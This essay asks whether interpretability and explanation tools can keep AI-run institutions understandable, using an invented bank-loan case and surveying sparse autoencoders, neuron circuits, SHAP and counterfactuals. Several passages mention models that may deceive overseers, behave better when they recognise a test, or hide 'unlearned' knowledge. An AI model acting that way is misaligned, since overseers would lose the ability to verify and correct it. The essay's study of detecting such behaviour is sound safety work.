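# Can interpretability and explanation tools keep an AI-run society understandable?

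## What would it mean for an AI-run society to stay understandable?

Researchers who work on explaining artificial intelligence study why AI systems behave as they do. Most of this research concerns single models. When a program scores an applicant or labels an image, for example, researchers try to find out which parts of the input or which internal processes led to the result. Meanwhile, firms and public bodies are giving AI systems more of the work of lending, trading and administration, and some of those systems have begun to interact with one another. If this continues, people could live with decisions that nobody can explain. Whether explanation tools can prevent that depends on how well they work, what they cost, and what "understandable" means for something as large as a society.

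### A refused loan

In an invented case, a woman asks her bank for a loan to open a bakery. A scoring model takes in her income, debts and payment history and returns 540. An AI agent at the bank combines the score with her documents, queries a data supplier's agent about a missing tax record, gets a reply and drafts a refusal. The regulator's automated check finds no signs of unlawful discrimination in the letter, which goes out without any person at the bank, the supplier or the regulator having opened the file.

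The score comes from a neural network, a program built from many simple units that pass numbers to one another. The strength of each connection is also a number, which a training procedure adjusts over many past cases until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Because no person chose these numbers, the bank's engineers can print out all of them and still be unable to say why the applicant scored 540.

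The bank's agent is a different kind of system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act through tools, observe the outcome and repeat. When two or more agents can affect what the others do or know, they form a multi-agent system. The bank's agent and the supplier's agent form a small one.

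The bakery case is somewhat ahead of current practice. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, online marketplaces, financial firms and start-ups, and found that by mid-2026 some were building agents to turn submitted documents into structured data or answer customers' queries, within tight limits. Hardly any were deliberately connecting agents to one another, except in coding tools that hand subtasks to helper agents. They still expect agents from different organisations to interact more often as customers and suppliers deploy their own.

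### Three levels at which to ask "why?"

At the level of the model, the question is how it turned the applicant's data into a 540. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability work on this question by trying to explain a network through its internal parts and what each part causes. So far they can explain only some of what a large model does.

At the level of the deployed system, an explanation has to cover the model and the instructions, tools, documents and thresholds around it. Suppose the score of 540 was good enough, and the refusal happened because the bank's agent treated the supplier's reply, "no record found", as evidence of unpaid tax. Even a perfect explanation of the scoring model would then not explain the refusal.

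Understanding a society of AI systems requires looking beyond the individual applicant's file. Suppose small food businesses across the region have been unable to borrow since the spring. Several banks rent the same agent from one vendor, every refusal enters a credit record, and other banks' models take those records as input. Each decision may look defensible when an auditor examines it alone. Reid and colleagues describe both parts of this problem. Copies of one agent share its flaws, so they make errors together in a way that employees who think independently would not. Some failures also arise only from the interaction between agents, so there is no single faulty agent to find.

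The regulator's check makes matters harder because it is one more system that somebody has to understand. AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) warns that the human operators may struggle to understand and verify that oversight. A regulator that automates its checks would face the same difficulty with less access to the systems involved.

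### Legibility and its four questions

Legibility is the degree to which people can find out what a system did, why it did it, and what would change its behaviour. For someone affected by the system, it also means being able to find out what would have changed the outcome and who can change it.

Establishing what happened is mostly a matter of keeping records when only one agent is involved. With several agents, Reid and colleagues point out, investigators may have to reconstruct the chain of actions afterwards, depending on how each party designed its logs. In the bakery case, the bank holds one part of the chain and the supplier another. Even a complete log does not settle much by itself. Bengio and colleagues rightly list auditability and legibility as separate principles for managing agents, because ten thousand lines of time-stamped messages may satisfy an auditor without helping the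 applicant understand what happened.

Answering "why" requires an explanation, an account of a behaviour's causes that a person can follow. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what actually caused the behaviour. If the refusal letter cites low income when the missing tax record decided the matter, the letter is clear and plausible but unfaithful. Reid and colleagues raise this problem in discussing agents whose messages to one another drift into shorthand that humans cannot read. One remedy they suggest is to require a readable justification alongside each message, though they note that the justification may not reflect the reasoning that produced the action.

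The applicant often cares most about what would have changed the decision. She may care little about how the credit model works if she can learn that a copy of one tax form would have reversed the decision. For the region's bakers as a group, the answer is a different kind of change, perhaps a limit on how many lenders can depend on one vendor's agent, and more tax paperwork wouldn't bring that about.

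"Who can change it" is about authority. The bank can correct its agent's instructions but not the supplier's database, and the regulator may be able to order a correction without knowing which one is needed. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), people must understand what is being done to them before they can meaningfully contest it. European law already recognises something similar. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which Bengio and colleagues cite, is headed "Right to explanation of individual decision-making". Judging by that heading, it would help the woman with her own refusal, but it is less clear that it would help anyone ask why a whole region's bakers cannot borrow.

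All four answers depend on who is asking. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats opacity as a relation between a system and its user: some systems are understandable in principle but not in practice to the people who work with them, while others may be beyond the understanding of any human, including their developers. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, distinguishes opacity caused by complexity from opacity caused by companies withholding their models, data and prompts as trade secrets. Better interpretability research could reduce the opacity caused by complexity, but disclosure rules are needed to address secrecy, because even a perfect explanation tool would not help an applicant whose bank declines to run it.

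Abiri argues that accuracy does not make power legitimate, because people subject to a decision need to be able to recognise it as rightfully made, and they cannot do so when the logic behind it is invisible to them. On this view, a lender would still owe applicants a decision they can understand, even if it could show that its system predicts defaults more accurately than its old loan officers did and treats comparable applicants alike. This is a claim about what institutions owe people, so it will not persuade a reader who cares only about outcomes. But that reader has a practical reason to want understandable decisions, since someone has to establish that the decisions are good and be able to notice when they no longer are.

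### Losing leverage and losing sight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest statement of the fear that people will no longer be in that position. It argues that humanity could lose control of its institutions through many small, individually sensible decisions to replace people with AI, without any AI system seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests tolerably well. Part of the reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The larger reason, they argue, is that institutions need people. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have reasons to educate people and keep them reasonably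 content. If AI can do the work more cheaply, that need fades. Firms and governments that hold back from using AI lose ground to those that adopt it, and the institutions that remain have less reason to serve people they no longer depend on. They cite, as a partial precedent, states that live on oil revenue and can give less attention to their citizens.

Replacing workers with AI can make a society harder to understand. A loan officer has some leverage over the bank, since she can bend a rule, raise an objection or refuse to sign. She also knows what is going on, and a customer, a manager or a court can question her. Replacing her with AI removes both her leverage and her knowledge. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same in government, where officials can be questioned but AI decision processes may be too complex for meaningful review, and any review may itself rely on more AI. In law, they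 suggest, AI systems that draft and interpret laws might favour rules that machines handle easily, until citizens cannot navigate the legal system without AI help. Financial markets might become too fast and complex for people to make informed decisions or regulate them effectively.

Each of the two losses makes the other worse. A voter who cannot tell which policy cut off lending to small businesses cannot vote against it, so her formal power is worth less. And people who cannot see how an institution works will struggle to notice that it has stopped working for them. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough measure of how well humans can understand it, and requiring AI systems or their outputs to meet high standards for being understandable to humans in fields such as law and science. When discussing limits on AI's influence, they concede that measures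 that sacrifice economic value create incentives to evade them. A requirement to be understandable would surely create the same incentives wherever it slowed work down.

The argument rests on mechanisms and historical parallels, and it includes no measurement showing that the loss is under way. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this family of scenarios, points out that they assume, openly or tacitly, uninterrupted progress in AI. Another fair objection is that nobody has ever understood the economy. Kulveit and colleagues themselves use the example of a cup of coffee, which reaches the customer through the labour of countless people she will never meet. Yet in that chain a grower understood the crop, a shipping clerk understood the freight, and anyone patient enough could have asked them. A society can perhaps get by on understanding that is spread across many people.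 The bakery case is worse because several links in the chain have no person who understands them.

The part of the argument about understanding also needs weaker assumptions than the rest. It requires AI only to produce more than human experts can read, not to surpass them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that in AI research, the volume of output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts. It quotes a prediction by the AI company Anthropic that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as its model, Claude, can generate it. The obvious way to relieve such a bottleneck is to approve work without understanding it, and the paper calls such approval meaningless.

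Science shows the problem more clearly, because there the output may be entirely correct. According to *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), if AI systems produce verified findings faster than people can absorb them, the share of findings that anyone understands will fall, and the rest will resemble an archive more than an addition to knowledge. People could still understand more in total than ever before. The falling share becomes a problem when people depend on findings that no one understands.

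### Five tests for an explanation

Tools meant to close this gap range from methods that probe a network's internals to AI systems that write accounts of their own behaviour. They can fail in different ways, and a tool that works well on one model in a laboratory may be useless to a bank's customers. Five tests make it possible to compare these tools.

- Is the explanation faithful? The direct check is to alter the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes. If the letter blames low income, the bank can raise the income figure in a copy of the file and run it again.
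- Does it predict new cases? Someone who holds the explanation should forecast the next applicant's result better than someone who does not.
- Does it guide intervention? It should show where to act, and acting there should have the expected effect without upsetting something else.
- Can people afford it? The price includes computing, but also the hours of those who must read and check the result, for every system and every new version.
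- Does it reach the people who need it? An engineer's diagram of a network may pass the other four tests and be of no use to the baker or to a judge.

A tool can meet some standards for understanding and fail others. The rule "this bank refuses bakeries" may predict loan decisions very well without explaining their cause. A faithful account of every step in the scoring model could be too long for anyone to read. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* recommends that, since nobody can understand everything, researchers should at least know which parts they do understand and focus their effort where a failure would do the most harm. That is a sensible rule for lending too. The paper also allows researchers to put off understanding when a faster result would save many lives, provided that the decision is explicit and open to review.

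The purpose of an explanation determines how demanding the last test is. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* contrasts two standards. The first, which follows the philosopher John Rawls's view of legitimacy, requires justifications to be accessible to everyone a decision binds, including non-experts. The second, meant to protect people from arbitrary power, requires only that those affected understand enough to object. This lower standard is more realistic for a society full of AI systems, but even it is not met in the bakery case.

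None of the tests specifies how much understanding is enough. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) expresses doubt that anyone can be confident about how much is enough for the most advanced systems, because their capabilities are hard to inspect and they may deceive. It suggests that knowing such a system can't be understood might itself be useful. This also applies in more ordinary settings. For example, a bank that finds it can't explain why its agent refuses loans to bakers can assign a loan officer to those applications again.

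## How much of a single model can mechanistic interpretability explain?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the internal parts of networks, mostly language models like the one inside the bank's agent. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which has done much of this research. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he compares the goal to an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. So far, researchers can convincingly explain some small pieces of behaviour in large models, and they disagree about how quickly they could explain the rest.

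### Splitting a model's activity into features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates the list layer by layer. In each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, and then a block called an MLP processes each token separately. Each of the MLP's thousands of neurons computes a number, its activation, and adds a fixed pattern to the token's list in proportion to that number. Researchers begin by running a large body of text through the model and recording these activations.

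The recordings are hard to read because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. In one small language model, Anthropic researchers found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

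If that is right, researchers need to recover the combinations, and their main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. It is a second network that takes in a list of activations *x*, turns it into a much longer list of feature activities *f*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the first half as *f* = *g*(*W*(*x* − *b*₁) + *b*₂). Here *W* is a table of learned weights, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are learned offsets, and *g* is traditionally a function that turns negative numbers into zero. To rebuild the activations, the autoencoder multiplies each feature's activity by that feature's own fixed pattern and adds up the results, which gives an approximation *x̂*. In the classic version, training minimises this loss:

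L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. It discourages the autoencoder from discarding information. Without it, the autoencoder would minimize the loss by switching every feature off. The second term adds up the activity of all the features. This penalizes each active feature, so the autoencoder can't simply rebuild the activations from a dense mixture as unreadable as the original. Raising λ, which sets the balance between the two terms, leaves fewer features active at once but makes the reconstruction worse.

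Researchers, or AI systems working for them, label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most. In 2023, Anthropic researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Amodei reports that the company later found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. But Amodei writes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

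### Following a circuit from prompt to answer

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. Researchers look for that explanation in a circuit, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines as part of the model's full graph of computations. The graph's nodes are features or other components, and its edges are the flows of information between them.

To find a circuit, researchers draw an attribution graph for a particular prompt. They estimate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and keep the strongest links. A common estimate multiplies the change in a feature's activity from a baseline by how sensitive the answer is to small changes in that feature. Anthropic's graphs use transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate what an MLP computes.

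Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The word "Dallas" activates a Dallas feature, which activates a Texas feature through a circuit for "located within". Texas and "capital" together activate Austin, which the model gives as its answer. The word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so this path suggests that the model took an intermediate step and didn't simply recall that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

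The graph is a hypothesis until someone tests it by changing the model's internal features. If the Texas feature is a real step, suppressing it should make "Austin" less likely, and substituting California should push the model towards "Sacramento". Arora and colleagues studied the same kind of question in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and found small groups of neurons that handled specific steps, such as getting from a city to its state. They could change the model's answer by altering those groups.

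They also use a standard score for how faithful a circuit is. It starts from a quantity *m*, the strength of the model's preference for a right answer over a wrong one. After "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The score is:

Faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

To measure *m*(circuit), researchers set everything outside the circuit to its average activity, and for *m*(nothing) they do the same to every part. A score of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the model's whole preference. Researchers also knock out the circuit and keep the rest, which should make the preference disappear if the circuit is complete.

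Even a successful intervention can mislead researchers about what neurons do. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose 12 neurons in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the original 12 neurons' values with values from other capital questions, the answers barely changed. The neurons were supplying a nearly constant signal that the model needed whichever city the question was about, rather than knowledge about capitals.

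It is hard to say how much of a model's behaviour such circuits cover. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits by hand and expected a model to contain millions. Automated methods are faster, and *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier pipeline that discovered thousands of circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features. But a count of circuits doesn't measure how many of them explain a behaviour well enough for a person to predict it.

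### Why confidence in features fell

By 2024 and 2025, many researchers were disappointed with sparse autoencoders. The blog Astral Codex Ten recounts that different teams mapped the same model and got different features. Some labels also oversimplified what the features responded to. A feature that seemed to stand for God might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to religion.

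A more basic problem is that the summary scores commonly used to judge sparse autoencoder features often couldn't distinguish trained networks from networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. One possible reason is that text has its own structure, which a random network largely preserves. A feature labelled "legal language" might then describe the input documents without showing what the network learned to do with them. Some features in trained models clearly do come from learned computation, but a readable label isn't enough to show which.

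Linear probes, a simpler tool, have also outperformed sparse autoencoders on some tasks. To build a probe for harmful requests, for example, researchers collect the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests and find the direction that best separates the two groups. They then measure how far new activations point in that direction. Latent Space, a podcast and newsletter for AI engineers, reports that classifiers trained on raw activations sometimes do better than sparse-autoencoder features at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data. Arora and colleagues likewise note that methods trained on labelled examples often outperform sparse autoencoders.

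Probes are already useful in safety testing. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic built one to detect whether its model Claude Mythos was treating a situation as a test, and got a positive reading between 8% and 17% of the time. This matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. But the probe doesn't show how the model recognises a test or what it does as a result, and researchers have to know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, which is probably the best remaining argument for using one.

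In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team narrowed its aims to solving specific problems with whatever method works best. That is a sensible response to these results, but it also means giving up, at least for now, on a full account of how a model works.

In an essay from the same year, Amodei argues for keeping the larger ambition. Developers worry that a model might learn to deceive them, and they can't rule this out by watching its behaviour, because a deceptive model would behave well while watched. Looking inside the model could provide independent evidence. He adds that the law requires explanations for some decisions, such as mortgage assessments, so lenders cannot use models that nobody can explain.

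He describes a race between interpretability and AI capabilities. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability can become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Yet he thinks AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He cites as evidence of progress an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. That is encouraging, but the teams knew there was a flaw to find. The need for reliable diagnosis is also not evidence that it will be feasible by a particular date.

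### The dispute over neurons

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, announced that the case for superposition, which he had helped to establish, was mostly wrong. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers gave up on individual neurons too early. If he is right, researchers can study a network's own parts without first using a second network to untangle them.

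Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years researchers treated it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its response. He also retrained a version of InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, without changing its size or training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, but he says 99–100% of them are in the new version.

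For language models, he proposes "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the fully trained neuron might think it responded to an arbitrary mixture of text.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The Hindustan Times also reports his results for GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. He had interpreted 1.7% of them in 2023, when he was at OpenAI, and now finds that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

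The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models and methods, and counting each neuron's two poles separately lets a neuron with one meaning on each side pass twice. The GPT-2 XL figures at least come from the same model. A result of 70% in a sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is smaller than the uncertainty over what counts as "one main meaning".

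Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, makes this objection. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

The definition is hard to settle because a neuron can respond to unrelated inputs but have a single effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by two Anthropic researchers (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), describes a neuron that responds both to a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely. Across the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports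 Cammarata, but only on what neurons contribute to the output.

Other neurons are hard to capture in a single description. *DUNE* (2026) describes two in a small Gemma model from Google. One responds to web styling and conversational prose, and the other responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software. The model's small size may explain this mix, since Cammarata expects neurons in larger models to respond to a narrower range of text.

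Cammarata accepts that his percentages depend on where one draws the line, and says it matters more why things share a neuron. The grouping helps explain how the network works if the things are similar in a way the network uses, but reveals almost nothing if it is arbitrary. Asking why is better than asking for a percentage, but a clever person can find something in common between almost any two things, so a unifying description needs to be tested on cases its author hasn't seen.

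Goodfire's promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November and tests descriptions in this way. The researchers had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write short descriptions of them. A second AI system, given only a description, could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text, and knowing that a neuron responds to Colorado, for example, is enough to rule out most text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and used its description to simulate what it would have done. Within the range of strong activations, the simulation repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

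The paper examines a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B remains preliminary. Its conclusion is also more modest than the essay's. Most neurons have a single role or one that matters far more than the others, but some are "genuinely polysemantic".

Arora and colleagues offer evidence from outside Goodfire. On the test with "have" and "has", they found that about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits of neurons were as small and faithful as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured features partly because researchers measured the output of an MLP, where the contributions of its neurons are already mixed. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about a hundred times smaller.

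Cammarata's claim therefore has real support, but not enough to justify the level of excitement about it. One OpenAI employee suggested that people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February, according to IBTimes UK, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. The excitement and the money at stake don't make the results wrong, but they are good reasons to want other groups to repeat them.

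### From labelled parts to a predictable model

Even if Cammarata is right that researchers can label nearly every neuron, Nanda's other objection would still stand. According to the Hindustan Times, he worries that researchers may make sense of some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee a complete picture. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects sounds harmless, but combined with a neuron for socks it could form part of a plan to take over the world. A label describes a neuron only in the situations where someone examined it, so it may miss a combination that matters for safety.

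Experiments on groups of neurons show how hard it is to identify which combinations matter. Goodfire asked Qwen3-32B a riddle based on *The Lion King*, and the model correctly answered "Scar". After researchers removed a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons, it answered "Simba", an intermediate step in the reasoning. To find out how much of such a group is necessary, Yavuz ran similar experiments on three smaller models. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and overwrote them with their values from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. This shifted the models' preference to the intermediate step in 28 of 32 cases. He then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group.

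The whole group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, as few as four neurons were enough in one of the models. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change the answer. An engineer who found one of these subsets could correctly say that it controlled the answer, but would be wrong to assume that removing it left the model no other way to reach that answer. The groups also had much weaker effects on other questions, so each experiment explained little beyond one answer.

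Every method also leaves something out. A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly. Arora and colleagues point out that the remainder is an error term nobody can interpret, and that features can split into several narrower ones or absorb parts of each other. Their neuron circuits avoid the error term, but their method for tracing influence through the model treats its attention pattern as fixed. The resulting graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the token it came from.

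Descriptions of neurons work best for strong activations, and the weaker ones seem to matter little on average. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in most of the model's MLP neurons, and its prediction error on ordinary text rose by only 2.9%. That average can hide a large effect on rare inputs, which are often the ones that matter for safety. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of the field, has suggested that much of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter" (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*). Some researchers try to avoid these problems by training networks to be sparse from the start, while others doubt that the behaviour of a complex system can be explained by its parts at all.

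Partial understanding is still useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model, and helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge appear to hide that knowledge without removing it.

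In that last case the tool showed that an assurance was false, which is easier than showing that one is true. Finding the hidden knowledge once is enough to show that it is still there, but showing that it is gone would require ruling out every other place it could be. Likewise, if an examiner found neurons in the bank's scoring model that tracked applicants' ethnicity and lowered their scores, this would be strong evidence of discrimination. Finding none would not rule out discrimination, because the model could still be discriminating through a combination of neurons that each looked harmless.

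## Can explanations fitted to a model's inputs and outputs be trusted?

An examiner who cannot look inside the bank's scoring model can still send it applications and record the scores. Many post-hoc explanation methods, which explain a finished model, need only this access, so they work on almost any model. Firms in finance and medicine already use them. Their main weakness is that models with very different behaviour can receive the same explanation.

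In papers on these methods, "feature" means an input such as income or debt. The word also refers to the unrelated internal features that sparse autoencoders find, so "input" is less ambiguous.

### Three ways to explain a score

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which approximates a complicated model with a simple one that holds only near a particular case. For the applicant who scored 540, a program makes many copies of her file with small changes, such as a slightly higher income or slightly lower debts. It runs the copies through the scoring model and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. If the formula adds three points for every extra $1,000 of income, that is LIME's estimate of how income affects her score.

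Researchers call this formula a surrogate, and it depends on several choices, such as how far the copies may stray from the original. If the model's output is a probability, a linear surrogate can predict impossible values such as 120%. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two ways to avoid this, but with either one, the numbers in the formula no longer correspond directly to changes in the probability.

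Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP. It uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members, and which researchers have since applied to the actions of AI agents. In SHAP, the members are the applicant's inputs and the proceeds are her score. The credit that goes to input *i* is its Shapley value:

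φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *d* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's average score when only the inputs in *S* are known, so the second bracket is what *i* adds when it joins that group. The first bracket is a weight. If the inputs join one at a time, there are *d*! possible orders, and the weight is the share of them in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore what *i* adds on average over all orders.

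The credits add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. Two inputs that always add the same amount get equal credit, and an input that never adds anything gets none. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one way of assigning credit has a set of desirable properties like these.

That result leaves open how to run the model when an input is left out. A scoring model needs some value for job tenure, so the program has to fill one in. It can use a fixed value, the tenure of a random applicant, or the tenure of applicants who resemble this one, and each choice leads to different Shapley values. Using a random applicant's tenure can produce a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that Kernel SHAP, a common version, assumes the inputs are independent.

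Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. With 20 inputs there are more than a million groups, and each extra input doubles the number. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient way to solve every case, although a fast method exists for models built from decision trees. For other models, programs usually estimate the values from a sample of groups.

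A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "you would have been approved if your income had been $2,000 higher". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as a way to help people understand, contest and alter automated decisions. If *x* is the applicant's file and *v* a list of changes to it, the program looks for:

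the smallest ‖v‖ for which decision(x + v) ≠ decision(x)

The size ‖*v*‖ depends on a human judgement, because someone has to decide how many dollars of income count as much as one year of tenure. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a strong counterfactual, which is the smallest change that changes the decision, from a weak one, which is any change that does so. Practical programs search near the applicant's own values and usually find only weak counterfactuals, so she may be told to earn $2,000 more when $500 would have been enough.

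### The same credit for opposite rules

Suppose one lender gives applicants a score of 100 if their income *and* tenure are high, and another does so if their income *or* tenure is high. Otherwise, each lender gives 0. An applicant with high income and high tenure gets 100 from each lender and is compared with someone who has neither.

| What is high | "And" lender | "Or" lender |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
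| Income only | 0 | 100 |
| Tenure only | 0 | 100 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |
| **Shapley value of income** | **50** | **50** |
| **Shapley value of tenure** | **50** | **50** |

Two inputs can join in only two orders. At the "and" lender, income adds nothing if it joins first and 100 if it joins second, for an average of 50. At the "or" lender, income adds 100 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, which is again an average of 50. Tenure also averages 50 at both lenders.

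Yet if the applicant changes jobs, her tenure drops to zero. Her score then drops to zero at the "and" lender but stays at 100 at the "or" lender. Someone who saw only "income 50, tenure 50" could not tell which would happen.

The properties that make Shapley values attractive guarantee this result. The two credits must add up to 100, the difference between having both inputs and having neither. They must also be equal, because each rule treats income and tenure alike. So any rule that treats the two alike and goes from 0 to 100 gets the same explanation, whatever it does when only one input is high, which is the only case where the two lenders differ.

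This happens because Shapley values split every interaction equally among the inputs involved, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes. At the "and" lender, neither input is worth anything alone and their interaction is worth +100, so each gets 50. At the "or" lender, each input is worth 100 alone, but having both is worth 100 less than the sum. Splitting that −100 equally takes 50 from each input, which leaves each with 50. Reporting the interaction separately would distinguish the lenders, and *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) discusses extended Shapley values that report interactions this way. However, this makes the explanation longer, since twenty inputs have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

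The split of credit also depends on which baseline case the actual case is compared with. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to the "and" rule. This related method adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a straight path from the baseline to the actual case. If the baseline has neither input, each gets half the credit. If it already has the first input, the second gets all of it. Both splits are correct, since each explains the change from a different baseline.

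A counterfactual does distinguish the two lenders. The smallest change that would lose the successful applicant her loan is to one input at the "and" lender and to both at the "or" lender. An applicant rejected with both inputs low would need to raise both at the "and" lender but only one at the "or" lender.

### Methods that disagree and models that deceive them

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had seen the results conflict. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

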